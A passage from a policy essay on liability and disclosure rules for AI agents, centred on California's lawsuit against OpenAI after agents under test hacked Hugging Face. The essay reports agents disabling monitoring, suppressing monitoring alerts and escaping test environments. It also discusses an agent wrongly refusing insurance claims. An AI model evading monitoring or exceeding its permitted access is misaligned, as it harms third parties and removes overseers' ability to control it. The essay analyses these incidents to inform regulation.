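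Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which is a more serious threat. Such an order would resemble a compliance notice, except that it would come after a lawsuit and a judge would have to work out what safe testing requires.

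In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also points to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would instead amend the federal law on computer hacking through their AI Agent Accountability Act, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). An operator, the person or firm that runs an agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face civil and criminal cases, and Murphy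 has said that executives might go to prison.

The developer's test fits the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI was measuring the models' ability to hack, so it could hardly deny knowing they had that ability, and the dispute would be about its safeguards. The operator's test is much harder to meet, since few firms know in advance that an agent will be reckless. "Reasonable safeguards" is also vague without a regulator's standard, so this bill would work better alongside duties than in place of them. The bill would not help D, because refusing an insurance claim is not hacking.

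An earlier and broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could bring product liability claims, according to Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* text has separate sections on developers and deployers, a title on unconscionable limits to liability, and another on registering foreign providers. The last two address problems that D's case also raises, which are that contracts can push losses onto weaker firms and that developers can be beyond a court's reach.

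The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Blycha and colleagues point out that the court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale.

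The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. A person whose household agent deleted the family photographs could claim, possibly from A as well as B, and neither company could use a contract to avoid liability. Hugging Face could not claim, because the directive protects only individuals. Someone in D's position could not claim either, because their loss is purely financial.

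All three approaches can apply to a developer that no customer has appointed, and two can do so without a new AI statute. None would have made clear to OpenAI in May who had to stop the test. The threat of damages might encourage a company to appoint such a person, but a statutory duty would require it to.

### Penalties and candour

A developer that investigates its own models produces evidence that can be used against it, as does an insurer that monitors its agent closely. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report that AI agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A developer that had never looked for this behaviour would have given Bonta less evidence to cite. If rival laboratories conclude that OpenAI got into trouble for publishing too much, they may disclose less in future reports.

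If the state is right, OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents but has admitted to more than 80. That gap is evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure, which lets the company choose which incidents the public hears about. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of everything it knew and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

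A legislature can make hiding an incident cost a company more than reporting it. Suppose a regulator discovers one in five hidden incidents, and the maximum fine for hiding one is $1 million, as in California. The expected fine is then at most $200,000, which may be less than the legal fees that follow a public report. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, so the expected fine at the same rate of discovery would be at most €120 million. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, but the European figure is large enough to make a company consider reporting.

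Protecting the report itself would also help. An AI statute could copy the building rule that generally keeps a firm's own occurrence report from being used as evidence in a prosecution. Prosecutors could still use all other evidence, including logs, emails and witnesses. Hugging Face could still bring a claim, and a regulator could still penalise a company for running a test without monitoring. The protection should probably weaken with repeated incidents, because a company that has reported many escapes has had plenty of chances to fix its test environment.

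Employees who report problems need protection, since a junior engineer may know about an incident before any executive does. This protection matters most when the named executive does not want to hear about it. California's law protects certain staff who report serious dangers, and EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to go further and make companies publish their agents' traces, which record what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Traces would let outsiders check a company's account of what happened. They could also reveal customers' data and attack methods that work, so a company should first give the full traces to the regulator and publish an edited version later.

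C faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If its staff find 11 wrong refusals a week, and C promptly reports them and reopens the claims, fining C would mainly discourage other insurers from re-examining refusals. The regulator has good reason to fine C if its executive learns about the wrong refusals in March and tells nobody until D complains in June.
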